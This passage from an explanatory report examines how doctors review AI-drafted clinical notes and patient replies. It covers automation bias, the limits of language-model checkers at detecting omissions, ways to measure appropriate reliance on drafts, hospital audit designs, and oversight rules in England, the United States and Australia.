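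This is encouraging, but people answering questions about a record have a reason to follow the links, and a doctor with 20 notes to sign may not bother. Links also do little to reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. Software could instead mark the parts of the transcript that are missing from the note, but the doctor would then have to look through a lot of irrelevant text.

**Highlighted uncertainty.** Software could also highlight the least certain statements in a draft. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians on a more drastic version of this idea, in which the software withheld its inaccurate predictions. Seeing wrong predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions less accurate. Withholding these predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, and clinicians no longer overtreated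 more patients than they did without AI. But they more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, perhaps because they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. This increase occurred among clinicians who were new to AI but not among those with experience of it.

Highlighting could have a similar side effect if doctors read the unmarked text less carefully. It would also miss errors that the model generated with high confidence, and it can't mark a fact that isn't in the note.

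Doctors can check the riskiest parts of a draft first without new software. Bala advises starting with medications and diagnoses, which fits the audit by Fox and colleagues, in which missing or wrong information about allergies and medications was the largest group of errors. Other kinds of draft may need a different order. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers found 11 cases of invented outpatient follow-up and seven of invented advice about when to return to hospital.

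Another language model can compare the draft with the transcript before the doctor sees it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 pairs of notes. The notes in each pair were identical except for a single error planted in one of them. The researchers tried eight ways of asking a model to judge the notes and measured how often it gave the flawed note the lower score, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

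The eight methods ranked the notes correctly 79–94% of the time when the flawed note contained added or altered information, but only 50–63% when it left information out. In practice, a checker would have only one note, not a pair, and none of the methods could then tell notes with omissions from complete ones reliably enough to be useful. Asking "is anything missing?" gives the model no specific statement to verify.

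The researchers got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A cheaper, single-step version detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 notes have an important omission. The first version would correctly flag about 37 of them and wrongly flag about 23 complete notes, so most of its warnings would be correct. But 113 of the 940 unflagged notes would still have an omission. That is 12%, only slightly below the 15% among all notes, so a doctor couldn't safely assume that an unflagged note was complete. The real rates may also differ, because the settings that worked on the test notes didn't carry over to notes from commercial scribes. The researchers are again from Composo, though the weak results don't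 favor its tools.

Checkers can be unreliable on hallucinations too. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six models agreed only weakly with radiologists about which statements were hallucinations. The models missed some hallucinations and wrongly flagged other statements. Fox and colleagues cite a test with better results, in which the best checker had the patient's record and agreed with clinicians on 93% of the statements in hospital summaries.

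A checker also helps only if clinicians act on its warnings. Penda, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, used a model to check clinicians' decisions during visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. After Penda improved the tool and promoted its use, the share of their visits that ended with the most serious kind of warning unresolved fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. The model was checking a human's work, so the result may not apply to doctors reviewing an AI's draft with a second AI's comments beside it.

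## What is appropriate reliance when there is no single correct text?

Clinicians rely appropriately on a draft when they keep what is sound in it and correct what is not. Researchers developed measures of appropriate reliance for simpler advice that is either right or wrong, such as a yes or a no. No clinical study appears to have defined appropriate reliance on drafted text. The closest general proposals describe what could be measured, but nobody seems to have tested them on clinicians who edit drafts.

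### Yes-or-no advice

By the usual definition, people rely appropriately on yes-or-no advice if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Many studies simply compare people's final decisions with the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that this can't separate people who took the advice from people who already agreed with it. They therefore have people decide alone, see the advice and then decide again, which allows them to calculate two rates:

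relative AI reliance = times people switched to the right answer ÷ times they were wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times people kept their right answer ÷ times they were right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose a doctor decides for each of 100 messages whether the patient needs to be seen today.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Messages | Right final answers |
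|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 0.60. By the simpler method, she followed 75 of the 80 right pieces of advice (94%) and overruled only 6 of the 20 wrong ones (30%). But the 94% includes 60 messages where she already had the right answer, and the 30% counts ten messages she would have got wrong anyway as failures.

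The doctor gets 81 messages right with the AI's help, compared with 70 on her own and 80 for the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues would call this appropriate reliance, because they require the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. If she had kept only four of her ten right answers, she would have scored 79 and failed their test, even though that is nine more than she gets alone.

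In their experiment, 199 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw only the AI's verdict switched to the right answer 30% of the time and kept their own right answer 72% of the time. Their accuracy fell slightly, from 55.5% to 53.9%, but the researchers had chosen the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI switched to the right answer more often (39%) and kept their own right answer about as often (69%).

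Researchers don't agree on a measure even for this kind of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which ten used the simpler method, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "correct AI reliance" for switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but the term for this in the third approach is "beneficial over-reliance". Twenty of the 22 studies tested people without expertise in the task, so they are weak evidence about doctors.

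How often people follow advice also matters less than whether they follow it in the right cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. The doctor in the example sided with the AI in 19 of their 30 disagreements. A colleague who sided with it in 19 of them, chosen at random, would get about 76 messages right instead of the doctor's 81. A hospital's utilisation rate can't show this difference either, because two doctors who each use a fifth of their drafts may choose very different ones.

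### Why these rates don't transfer to drafts

A draft may explain a test result correctly but give the wrong dose and open with a clumsy greeting, so a doctor can use parts of it without accepting or rejecting the whole. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that people may rely on a model's words, its sentences or only its choice of topics.

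The choice of unit can change the result considerably. On the Dartmouth study's partly synthetic messages, the small models' plain-prompt drafts scored 0.16 for content. The same drafts scored 0.47 when Seegmiller and colleagues checked whether they covered the same themes as clinicians' replies, such as empathy or medical planning. The drafts often addressed the same topics as the clinicians but said something different about them.

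Measuring reliance involves an arbitrary choice even when the advice is a number. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested advice from language models partly on numerical estimates, using weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the AI's. If a doctor expects a recovery to take 10 days, the AI suggests 20 and she settles on 14, the weight is 0.4. Turning these weights into reliance rates requires a cutoff, and the paper reports results for 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. The doctor would count as relying on the AI at the lowest cutoff but not at the other two. Text is harder to measure because there is no obvious distance between two versions.

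Most messages have many acceptable replies, so no single one can serve as the right answer. Physicians at NYU disagreed even about which drafts were usable.

Both rates that Schemmer and colleagues use depend on what the person answered before seeing the advice. Hospitals almost never have that answer because doctors see the draft along with the message. A hospital could require doctors to write their own replies first, but then they would have little use for the drafts.

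### Is the final text safe?

Even without a single correct text, one can judge reliance by how safe the final text is, how carefully the clinician checked it, or how much the draft influenced it. These standards adapt ideas from research on advice to the editing of drafts. They help organise the problem but are not an established scheme.

Under an outcome standard, reliance on a draft is appropriate if the final text is free of harmful error. The best argument for this standard is that it doesn't require a single correct text. Ten different replies could all pass, and someone with the patient's chart could judge each one without knowing how the doctor produced it. The standard also addresses what matters most to the patient.

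The main objection is that a doctor can pass by luck. At the UC Davis rate of serious errors, a doctor who signed every draft unread would pass on about 95% of them. Her chance of signing 20 in a row without letting a serious error through would be roughly one in three.

Comparing the draft with the final text helps show what human review contributed. *For the record* cites research on speech-recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The 7.8% alone would be little evidence of the review's effect, because better software might have achieved the same rate without review.

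The standard also mixes reliance with skill. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people who sort images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let them see exactly when it is right. Both follow it in those cases and otherwise decide for themselves. Alone, one is 80% accurate and the other 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. Their results differ even though both rely on the AI perfectly. Similarly, a doctor may be right to reject a bad draft but then write a bad reply herself.

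Whether a doctor relied too much on a draft can depend on whether "outcome" means the text or what happens to the patient. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging by what happens afterward when a task has no agreed right answer. They would call it over-reliance if someone relied on the model and didn't get the desired result, which may not be clear for days or weeks. By that test, a doctor who used a draft to send sound advice would have over-relied if the patient ignored it. Judging the text by what the doctor could have known when she sent it avoids this problem.

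### Did the checking match the risk?

Under a process standard, reliance is appropriate if the doctor checked the draft as carefully as the risk required. This resembles Fok and Weld's strategy-graded reliance, in which people should follow an AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, following the AI is sensible even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong.

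With drafts, the doctor also has to decide how closely to check each part. She might compare every dose with the chart and skim the greeting. Suppose one dose in 200 is wrong and one greeting in ten is awkward. Checking the greetings would turn up 20 times as many faults, but even 20 awkward greetings matter less than one wrong dose. The decision-theoretic framework by Guo and colleagues follows the same logic, since it measures poor reliance by how much people lose from it rather than how often they err.

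The strongest argument for a process standard is that it judges doctors on what they could have known. It would also identify a doctor who signs drafts without reading them, before one of those drafts harms a patient. But a doctor could check a draft carefully, miss a wrong dose and still meet the standard, so it wouldn't protect the patient from that error.

It is also hard to say how much checking is enough, because this depends on what the doctor knows about the tool. Fok and Weld compare the problem to a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A doctor may similarly learn that her AI scribe makes more errors when a relative joins the conversation. If she knows only the average error rate, she can't tell which drafts need more checking.

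*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes another way to find out when a recommendation holds, by varying the information given to the model and seeing whether its answer changes. For example, a model might recommend rest for a fever until the prompt mentions chemotherapy. A doctor who knew this would check whether the patient was having chemotherapy before sending the advice. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so a stable recommendation isn't necessarily safe.

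Hospitals can't directly observe whether clinicians check drafts carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether people open a model's sources, and argue that heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even if the results look good. This measure would be unfair to a doctor who didn't open the medication list because she had prescribed the drug ten minutes earlier. Some advice is also much harder to check. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the answer, as a highlighted route helps someone check the solution to a maze. A link to the prescription would help a clinician verify a dose, but not a judgement such as whether to order an x-ray.

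### What would the clinician have written alone?

A counterfactual standard compares the final text with what the clinician would have written without the draft. Only this standard can show anchoring, because a safe and carefully checked reply may still contain advice that the clinician wouldn't otherwise have given. Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason for wanting to know the person's own answer, which is that it matters whether an AI led someone to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway.

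The main objection is that the doctor's own reply may be worse than the AI draft, as the ratings in the cataract study suggest. A doctor who accepts a draft that is better than what she would have written has been influenced by it, but she hasn't relied on it inappropriately.

Hospitals may even want drafts to influence doctors. One surgeon told Sharma and colleagues that some surgeons would ask a patient to return the day after an operation and others a week later, but the hospital would want them all to give the same advice. Another surgeon, however, valued being able to adapt his advice. He would answer a question about swimming differently for a rural patient, who might swim in a well, than for a city patient, who might swim in a pool. The comparison shows that a draft has made answers more alike, but it doesn't show whether patients benefit.

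It is also hard to find a substitute for the reply a doctor would have written without a draft. The cataract study compared edited drafts with answers written from scratch, but different doctors wrote those answers, so any difference could reflect the doctors' own habits. If a hospital chose at random which messages got drafts, it could estimate the drafts' average influence by comparing the two sets of replies, but it still wouldn't know what a particular doctor would have told a particular patient.

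The same review can meet one standard and fail another. The last case below is that of the cataract surgeon who kept the draft's advice on washing hair.

| Case | Outcome | Process | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor signs a sound draft unread | Pass | Fail | Unknown |
| A doctor checks carefully but misses a wrong dose | Fail | Pass | Fail if she would have written the right dose |
| A surgeon keeps "one week" although he would have said two | Pass if one week is safe | Probably pass, since he noticed and considered it | The draft changed his advice, for better or worse |

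A hospital needs the outcome standard to know whether patients are getting safe replies. Judging how a clinician reviews drafts also requires some evidence of process, and learning whether drafts are changing medical advice requires the counterfactual comparison. The outcome standard is the easiest to apply, and it is more informative if someone also records which errors were in the draft.

### Scoring each passage

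One way to measure appropriate reliance is to score the text passage by passage. The method described here is new and has not been validated, but it draws on published ideas. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring which components of a model's output people accept, and testing people with planted errors. Passage scoring also compares texts piece by piece, as the Dartmouth team did, but it gives credit for sound sentences that the clinician wouldn't have written herself.

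For passage scoring, independent reviewers with the patient's chart, or the recording of the visit, would divide the draft into passages that each make one point. They would mark each passage as sound, harmfully wrong or faulty but harmless, and then compare the draft with the final text:

correction rate = harmful errors corrected ÷ harmful errors present in the draft

retention rate = sound passages kept ÷ sound passages present in the draft

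new errors = harmful errors that the clinician introduced

A passage counts as kept if its meaning survives, even in different words.

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about her tablets. The chart says 3 mg, but the 100-word draft tells her to take 5 mg every evening. The other four passages are sound: a 40-word greeting, a reminder about Thursday's blood test, a warning not to take ibuprofen, and advice on when to seek urgent help for bleeding. Reviewer A replaces the greeting with 40 different words and misses the wrong dose. Reviewer B changes only the dose. Reviewer C corrects the eight-word dose sentence but deletes everything else.

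| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (words) | 40 | 1 | 93 |
| Correction rate | 0/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Retention rate | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0/4 |
| New errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By edit distance, A edited 40 times as much as B. Passage scoring ranks B above A, because B corrected the only harmful error and kept everything that was sound, while A left in an instruction for the patient to take too much warfarin.

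Reviewer C shows why the correction rate isn't enough on its own. Anyone can get a perfect correction rate by deleting the whole draft, but then this patient wouldn't learn when to seek urgent help. Counting new errors matters too. If B had also deleted the "not" from "do not take ibuprofen", she would have introduced a dangerous error and lowered her retention rate to 3/4, while raising her edit distance only to two.

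The retention rate could also penalise good editing. Doctors often delete detail that is correct but unnecessary, and patients may well prefer the shorter answer. Reviewers would therefore need to count only the sound passages that the patient needs. They would also need consistent rules for dividing the text into passages. If they split the greeting into three passages, C would have deleted six sound passages instead of four.

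Omissions, such as missing advice to seek urgent care, are harder to handle because there is no passage to mark. Reviewers would have to decide what the draft should have contained before they saw the final text, count each dangerous gap as a harmful error, and count it as corrected if the clinician filled it. Otherwise, a clinician could get a perfect score for sending a draft with a dangerous omission unchanged, as long as the passages it did contain were sound.

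Passage scoring would stop a doctor from looking careful merely because most of her drafts were good. If she signed everything unread, her correction rate would be zero. But at the UC Davis rate, reviewers would have to examine about 380 drafts to find 20 with a serious error, which is too many for a routine assessment of each doctor. Planting errors would produce enough cases much faster, though doctors who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

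The correction rate is also less informative than relative self-reliance, because it doesn't account for what the doctor believed before seeing the draft. If A had believed the dose was 5 mg before opening the message, the draft confirmed her mistake. If she had known it was 3 mg, the draft may have misled her, or she may not have read that line. Her correction rate would be the same in each case.

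Reviewers will also disagree about which passages are sound. Scoring only the passages they agree on should work reasonably well for doses and test dates, which they can look up. But it would leave out advice such as whether to wait one week or two, where a draft may be most likely to change a doctor's mind without anyone calling it an error.

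## How do health systems and regulators check that drafts are reviewed?

Hospitals can easily check that a clinician signed a draft, but they have few ways to tell whether the clinician read it. Regulators in England and the United States mostly leave this problem to the hospitals. Much of the monitoring data comes from clinicians' own edits, ratings and comments, so it is least informative when clinicians have stopped paying attention.

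### What hospitals and vendors monitor

The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI, an American group of health systems and technology companies, recommends using audit logs to confirm that clinicians review and sign AI-drafted notes, with a target of 100%. The logs can show whether a note entered the record unsigned or was signed too quickly for the doctor to have read it. But if the record system doesn't accept unsigned notes, a hospital will meet the sign-off target even if its doctors barely read the drafts.

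Logs also don't cover any scribe that staff use without local approval. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that some staff may do this.

Vendors also monitor how clinicians edit drafts. Abridge told KFF Health News, in the report carried by HealthDay, that it tests new versions of its scribe against old ones, then monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and free-text comments. Edits can reveal a recurring error, such as a drug name the scribe keeps mishearing, and comments can explain what went wrong. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, described an error made by a scribe. Her patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe wrongly inferred that she was vegetarian. An edit log would show only that a doctor deleted the word, while a comment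 could explain the mistake.

Edits, ratings and comments all depend on a clinician noticing the problem. If doctors stop reading drafts, they will edit less, complain less and have little reason to give low ratings. The vendor could see all three measures improve while more errors reach the record, so even when the measures agree, they are weak evidence that the drafts are getting better.

Reviewing a sample of charts can find errors that the clinician missed, but only if the reviewer has something to compare the note with. A reviewer who has only the chart might notice a dose that contradicts the medication list, but couldn't tell that the note left out chest pain the patient had mentioned.

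Harvey and colleagues, who relied on clinicians' self-audits in Hawaii, say that independent validation is difficult because the models are proprietary and differ between products. But an independent reviewer needs only the draft, the signed note and the recording, not access to the model. The recording may be hard to get because, according to CHAI, some vendors delete the audio immediately and others keep it for about 90 days. Early deletion protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence of whether the note was accurate.

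Hospitals also have to decide how many errors to accept. CHAI says there is no validated threshold. It suggests that before launch, unedited drafts should have well under 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. The 3.0 figure comes from a simulation. A scribe that averaged one such error per note would apparently pass. For signed notes, CHAI's target is zero known clinically significant errors, so a hospital that doesn't check for errors could also meet it.

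A small audit can also be falsely reassuring. If one signed note in 60 contained a serious error, as in the earlier illustration, a hospital that checked 100 notes would have about a 19% chance of finding no serious errors.

### Why satisfaction gets more attention than safety

Surveys are the easiest way to find out whether clinicians like a tool and feel less burdened by it. They can also reveal problems that don't appear in logs, such as a scribe that interrupts the visit. But surveys can't show whether the notes are accurate, since a doctor may like a scribe because she hasn't noticed its errors. CHAI warns against using clinicians' preferences as a proxy for correctness or safety.

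A scoping review in *The Lancet Digital Health* found that researchers often measure satisfaction but rarely audit accuracy. The review covered 52 studies published between 2023 and 2026, only four of them randomised trials, according to *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026). Clinicians were consistently satisfied, but audits of the notes found substantial error rates and recurring omissions. Few studies in live settings tracked errors systematically or graded their potential for harm.

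Yesil concludes that health systems are measuring satisfaction and ignoring basic patient safety. That goes somewhat further than the evidence he describes, because hospitals may run audits that they never publish. Without published audits, nobody outside the hospital can tell whether the notes are dangerous. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, make a similar point more cautiously. They accept that scribes seem to save time and often write reasonable notes, but say that researchers still need to compare clinical outcomes between scribes and other ways of taking notes.

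The *Lancet Digital Health* review proposes a checklist called REDI-ADS. Before launch, it calls for technical testing and a clear classification of errors. After launch, health systems would have to show that the scribe fits safely into clinical work, that patients have given clear consent, and that someone is monitoring safety over the long term.

Even measures with "safety" in their names may not count errors. For example, CHAI's Usability-Adjusted Safety Reliability Score combines a survey of how easy the software is to use with the change in after-hours work, so an AI scribe could score well even if its notes contained made-up diagnoses. But CHAI advises hospitals to report error measures separately so that errors aren't hidden in the combined score.

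Financial interests may also affect what gets published. *For the record* found that results on time savings were more consistently favourable in studies with declared financial ties to the product. This could happen without anyone distorting the results, because companies may choose to work with the hospitals where their product performs best. But it is still a reason for hospitals to collect some data independently, as NHS England tells them to.

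### Telling better drafts from less careful reading

If clinicians at a hospital change 30% of the text in AI drafts in the spring and 20% in the autumn, the drafts may have improved, or the clinicians may be reading less carefully. To find out which, the hospital could count the errors in the drafts and in the signed notes separately. *For the record* similarly suggests auditing important transcription errors in both unedited and edited notes and logging any that survive review.

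The plan described here builds on that suggestion, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. Each season, the hospital would draw a random sample of visits after the clinicians had signed their notes, so that nobody could take extra care over the chosen ones. It would have to do this before the vendor deleted the recordings. Independent clinicians would then score both the draft and the signed version of each note against the recording and the chart.

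The reviewers shouldn't know which version they have, because they might be more lenient towards a colleague's signed note. The hospital could give the two versions of each note to different reviewers in random order. It could also mix some spring notes into the autumn batch to check whether the reviewers had become stricter or more lenient.

The table shows what the hospital might find in 400 visits per season. The numbers are invented, though the spring error rate of 5% is close to the rate of serious errors at UC Davis. For simplicity, no draft has more than one serious error and clinicians introduce no new ones.

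| | Spring | Autumn, better drafts | Autumn, less careful reading | Autumn, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text edited | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Drafts with a serious error | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Errors corrected | 16 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Signed notes with a serious error | 4 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Correction rate | 80% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The edit rate is the same in all three autumn columns. If the drafts improved, clinicians had fewer errors to find and still corrected 80% of them. If clinicians read less carefully, they corrected only 40% of the errors, and the number of signed notes with errors tripled.

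In the last column, improvements in the software offset weaker review. An audit of signed notes alone would find four serious errors in both seasons, so nothing would seem to have changed. But the hospital would have become more dependent on the vendor's software without knowing it, and a bad update could do more damage than it would have done in the spring.

The main weakness of this plan is its small sample. A fall from 16 corrections out of 20 to 8 out of 20 probably isn't chance, but a fall from 16 out of 20 to 6 out of 10 could easily be chance. If scoring a visit took half an hour, 400 visits would take 200 hours, so many hospitals couldn't double the sample. They could also count less serious errors, which are far more common, but clinicians may reasonably leave some of those uncorrected.

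A hospital could also use software to flag suspicious drafts, then review more of those. Such a sample can overstate the overall error rate, as in Stanford's audit of drafted replies, so the hospital would have to adjust the results for how it chose the drafts.

CHAI recommends recording the model version used for each visit, which would help explain a change. For example, if the vendor updated the scribe in July, the hospital could run the old and new versions on the same recordings. Any difference between the drafts would be due to the software, because no clinician would have edited either set.

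The hospital should also split the results by workload. If clinicians correct 85% of serious errors on quiet days and 60% on busy ones, the schedule is a more likely cause than a general loss of vigilance. Ideally, the hospital would compare the same clinicians on both kinds of day, because those with the fullest schedules may see simpler patients.

Results by language matter because a scribe can work well on average but badly for some patients. *For the record* cites research in which speech recognition made more errors with non-native English speakers and with Black patients than with white patients. If drafts for these patients contain twice as many errors and clinicians correct the same share as for other patients, the signed notes will also contain twice as many. In a random sample of 400 visits, a group that makes up a tenth of patients would contribute about 40 visits and perhaps only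 two serious errors, so the hospital would need to sample more of that group's visits.

CHAI's fairness measures are easier to apply but less informative. They compare groups by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The threshold for action is a gap between groups of more than 0.10 on one measure and more than 0.15 on another, so a gap of 0.12 would require action on only the first. In a 1,500-word conversation, a gap of 0.10 means 150 more errors for one group than for the other. Word error rate also counts all errors equally, although mistaking "don't" for "do", an example Andrews gives, can reverse an instruction.

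Drafted replies need a different version of the plan because there is no recording. Reviewers could compare the draft and the sent reply with the patient's message and chart, and judge whether each was safe. They would also need to track how often clinicians discard drafts. If a hospital checked only the sent replies that began as drafts, it could conclude that the software had improved when clinicians had just become choosier about which drafts to use.

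### England's rules

NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve an AI scribe's output before anyone acts on it. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and continually audit its clinical documentation. It should also collect and analyse its own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer's, and teach staff that they remain responsible for reviewing drafts. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises individual clinicians to check that their organisation has approved a product before using it.

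This is more specific than a general instruction to keep a human involved, but NHS England does little to verify it. In January 2026 it published a registry of scribe suppliers, and 19 had signed up, according to Computer Weekly's *Oracle readies AI note-taker for NHS*. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England says it makes only "preliminary completion checks" on their submissions and doesn't endorse any supplier. A listing therefore shows that a supplier has submitted evidence about its product, but not whether doctors in a particular clinic read the drafts.

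The legal status of AI scribes as medical devices has also changed. In the second version of its guidance, NHS England said that a product that uses generative AI to summarise conversations would probably count as a medical device. Suppliers on the registry needed at least a Class 1 registration, the lowest class, which requires them to monitor the product after it goes on sale.

On 29 July, Britain's device regulator, the MHRA (2026), said that scribes intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. It does count products as devices if they are intended to support diagnosis or treatment, or if they take actions such as placing orders without a clinician's review. A scribe that recommends orders, as Epic's does in the United States, might therefore count as a device in Britain.

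The industry group techUK welcomed the decision. Its *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) describes the earlier classification as a cautious interim position, argues that regulation should match the risk, and says most scribes are administrative tools. But an administrative note can still contain a wrong dose, and once a product is no longer classified as a device, its supplier has no duty under device law to look for such errors after sale. Health service buyers can still require device classification or monitoring as a condition of purchase.

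The MHRA says its guidance doesn't change the law or clinicians' responsibility to verify the output of AI scribes. It asks hospital boards to make sure they have proper clinical oversight, training and procurement, and to watch for new functions that might turn a scribe into a medical device. The MHRA treats these scribes as low-risk partly because clinicians are supposed to review the output, but its announcement doesn't mention any check of its own on how carefully they do so. It leaves each hospital to find out whether the review happens.

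### The United States and Australia

American law also excludes some health software from the definition of a medical device, including software for administrative support and certain electronic records. AI scribes that only draft notes have generally stayed outside device review by the Food and Drug Administration. Software that recommends treatment can qualify for a separate exclusion if, among other conditions, the health professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. The law doesn't test whether the professional does so.

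Raj Ratwani, a MedStar Health researcher who studies how people use technology, told KFF Health News that there is "currently no safeguard in place" to vet AI scribes at the federal level. He fears that rules proposed by the federal health IT office would also weaken the safeguards on electronic records. The proposal would drop existing requirements that developers test their designs with clinicians and provide "model cards", which describe how an AI tool was built and tested. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the proposal was still going through the regulatory process in May.

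Supporters of the proposal say it would reduce the burden on developers and increase competition. Abridge's general counsel called it a "necessary modernization". Federal officials also say that few clinicians used the model cards, but the American Hospital Association and the American College of Physicians object to losing them. People also disagree about what the proposal means. Leigh Burchell, an executive at a records company, thinks companies would still have to test their designs but would no longer have to report the results.

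A hospital can learn about known weaknesses from a model card, and a user test might reveal a screen that makes errors hard to see. Neither would settle whether clinicians review drafts properly, because both happen before or apart from everyday use, when a tired doctor may have a dozen notes left to sign.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns clinicians about automation bias, which a simple instruction to review every draft doesn't mention. The warning may make some doctors more careful, but a hospital would need its own measurements to know whether it did.

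### Should the clinician carry the duty?

Making the clinician responsible for the final text makes sense because she is often the only qualified person who attended the visit and can correct the draft using details that no recording contains. It also gives the patient a named professional to question. If responsibility were divided vaguely among the doctor, the hospital and the vendor, each could blame the others for a wrong dose.

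The main objection is that clinicians may be responsible for a task that people do poorly. Clinicians miss some errors even when they know they are supposed to check a draft. *For the record* warns that they could become "liability sinks", people who take the blame when a system they don't control fails. Yesil Science's *Why NHS AI Scribes Need National Oversight* (2026) argues that introducing scribes without central safeguards shifts the whole burden of safety onto overworked doctors and vulnerable patients.

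The time needed for review strengthens the objection. At about four minutes per 1,000-word note, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need 80 minutes to read every note in full. Andrews and the psychotherapist Paul Boyer worry that employers will assign more work to fill the time they expect scribes to save. Doctors can be formally responsible for reading every line without having time in their schedules to do it.

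Tim Cooper, a British GP and a clinical director at the scribe vendor Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, rather than regulation. Training might well help, particularly if doctors learn which errors their own scribe tends to make. But experience didn't fully protect the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. Cooper's employer also benefits if people see missed errors as a training problem rather than a fault in the product.

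Clinicians have a duty to check drafts, but they aren't always the only ones legally liable. NHS England warns health service organisations that they may still face claims over AI products, especially where they owe the patient a duty of care that they can't delegate. It advises them to set out the supplier's responsibilities and liability in the contract. Andrews wants clinicians and vendors to share accountability for accuracy.

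CHAI recommends keeping evidence for each visit, partly to help defend against lawsuits. It notes that ambient documentation is already the subject of litigation and that insurers are narrowing their cover for AI. These records could also count against a doctor. A log might show that she signed a note after ten seconds but not that her employer had booked patients every ten minutes. If a hospital keeps records of signing times, it would be fairer to keep the appointment schedules as well.

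Clinicians can remain responsible for the final text without being responsible for everything that makes errors likely. The vendor is mainly responsible for fixing a high error rate in the drafts. If clinicians correct far fewer errors on busy days, the hospital should give them more time to review drafts. If one doctor misses errors that colleagues with the same workload usually catch, it is reasonable to raise this with her. Audits would need to measure draft errors and corrections separately to support any of these judgements.

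### What patients are told

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health care providers to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message containing clinical information, and how to reach a human. AI-drafted messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed are exempt.

The exemption for reviewed messages makes sense if review turns the draft into the clinician's own advice. It also gives hospitals a reason to record every message as reviewed, since reviewed messages don't need the disclaimer. State licensing bodies can act on violations, but the law doesn't create a routine check that a clinician read the message. A patient who gets an unread draft may not be able to tell that the hospital should have labelled it.

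Patients can't reliably tell for themselves whether a person or a chatbot wrote a reply. Hu and colleagues describe a survey in which 392 Americans identified the writer correctly only about 65% of the time. In a live pilot, patient advisers couldn't tell the difference for 76% of messages.

Some hospitals may fear that patients will dislike a reply if they know AI helped to write it. Cavalier and colleagues tested this in a survey experiment at Duke University, which Hu and colleagues summarise. The 1,455 respondents, from a patient advisory committee, read replies to three invented messages of low, medium and high seriousness. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote others, which two physicians lightly edited.

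Respondents preferred the AI replies at every level of seriousness, whether or not they knew that AI was involved. Telling them lowered their satisfaction slightly, and they liked the shortest disclosure best. The experiment suggests that hospitals can disclose AI use without lowering satisfaction much. But the respondents were judging replies to another person's hypothetical problem, and they may react differently to news about their own cancer. They also couldn't be expected to spot unsafe advice, so their preference is no evidence that the AI replies were safer.

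A short disclosure may be popular partly because it leaves out things patients would want to know. *For the record* cites research on scribes in which 81.6% of patients consented after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% after a fuller one that covered data storage and corporate involvement. So a high consent rate can mean that patients trust the tool or that they know little about it.

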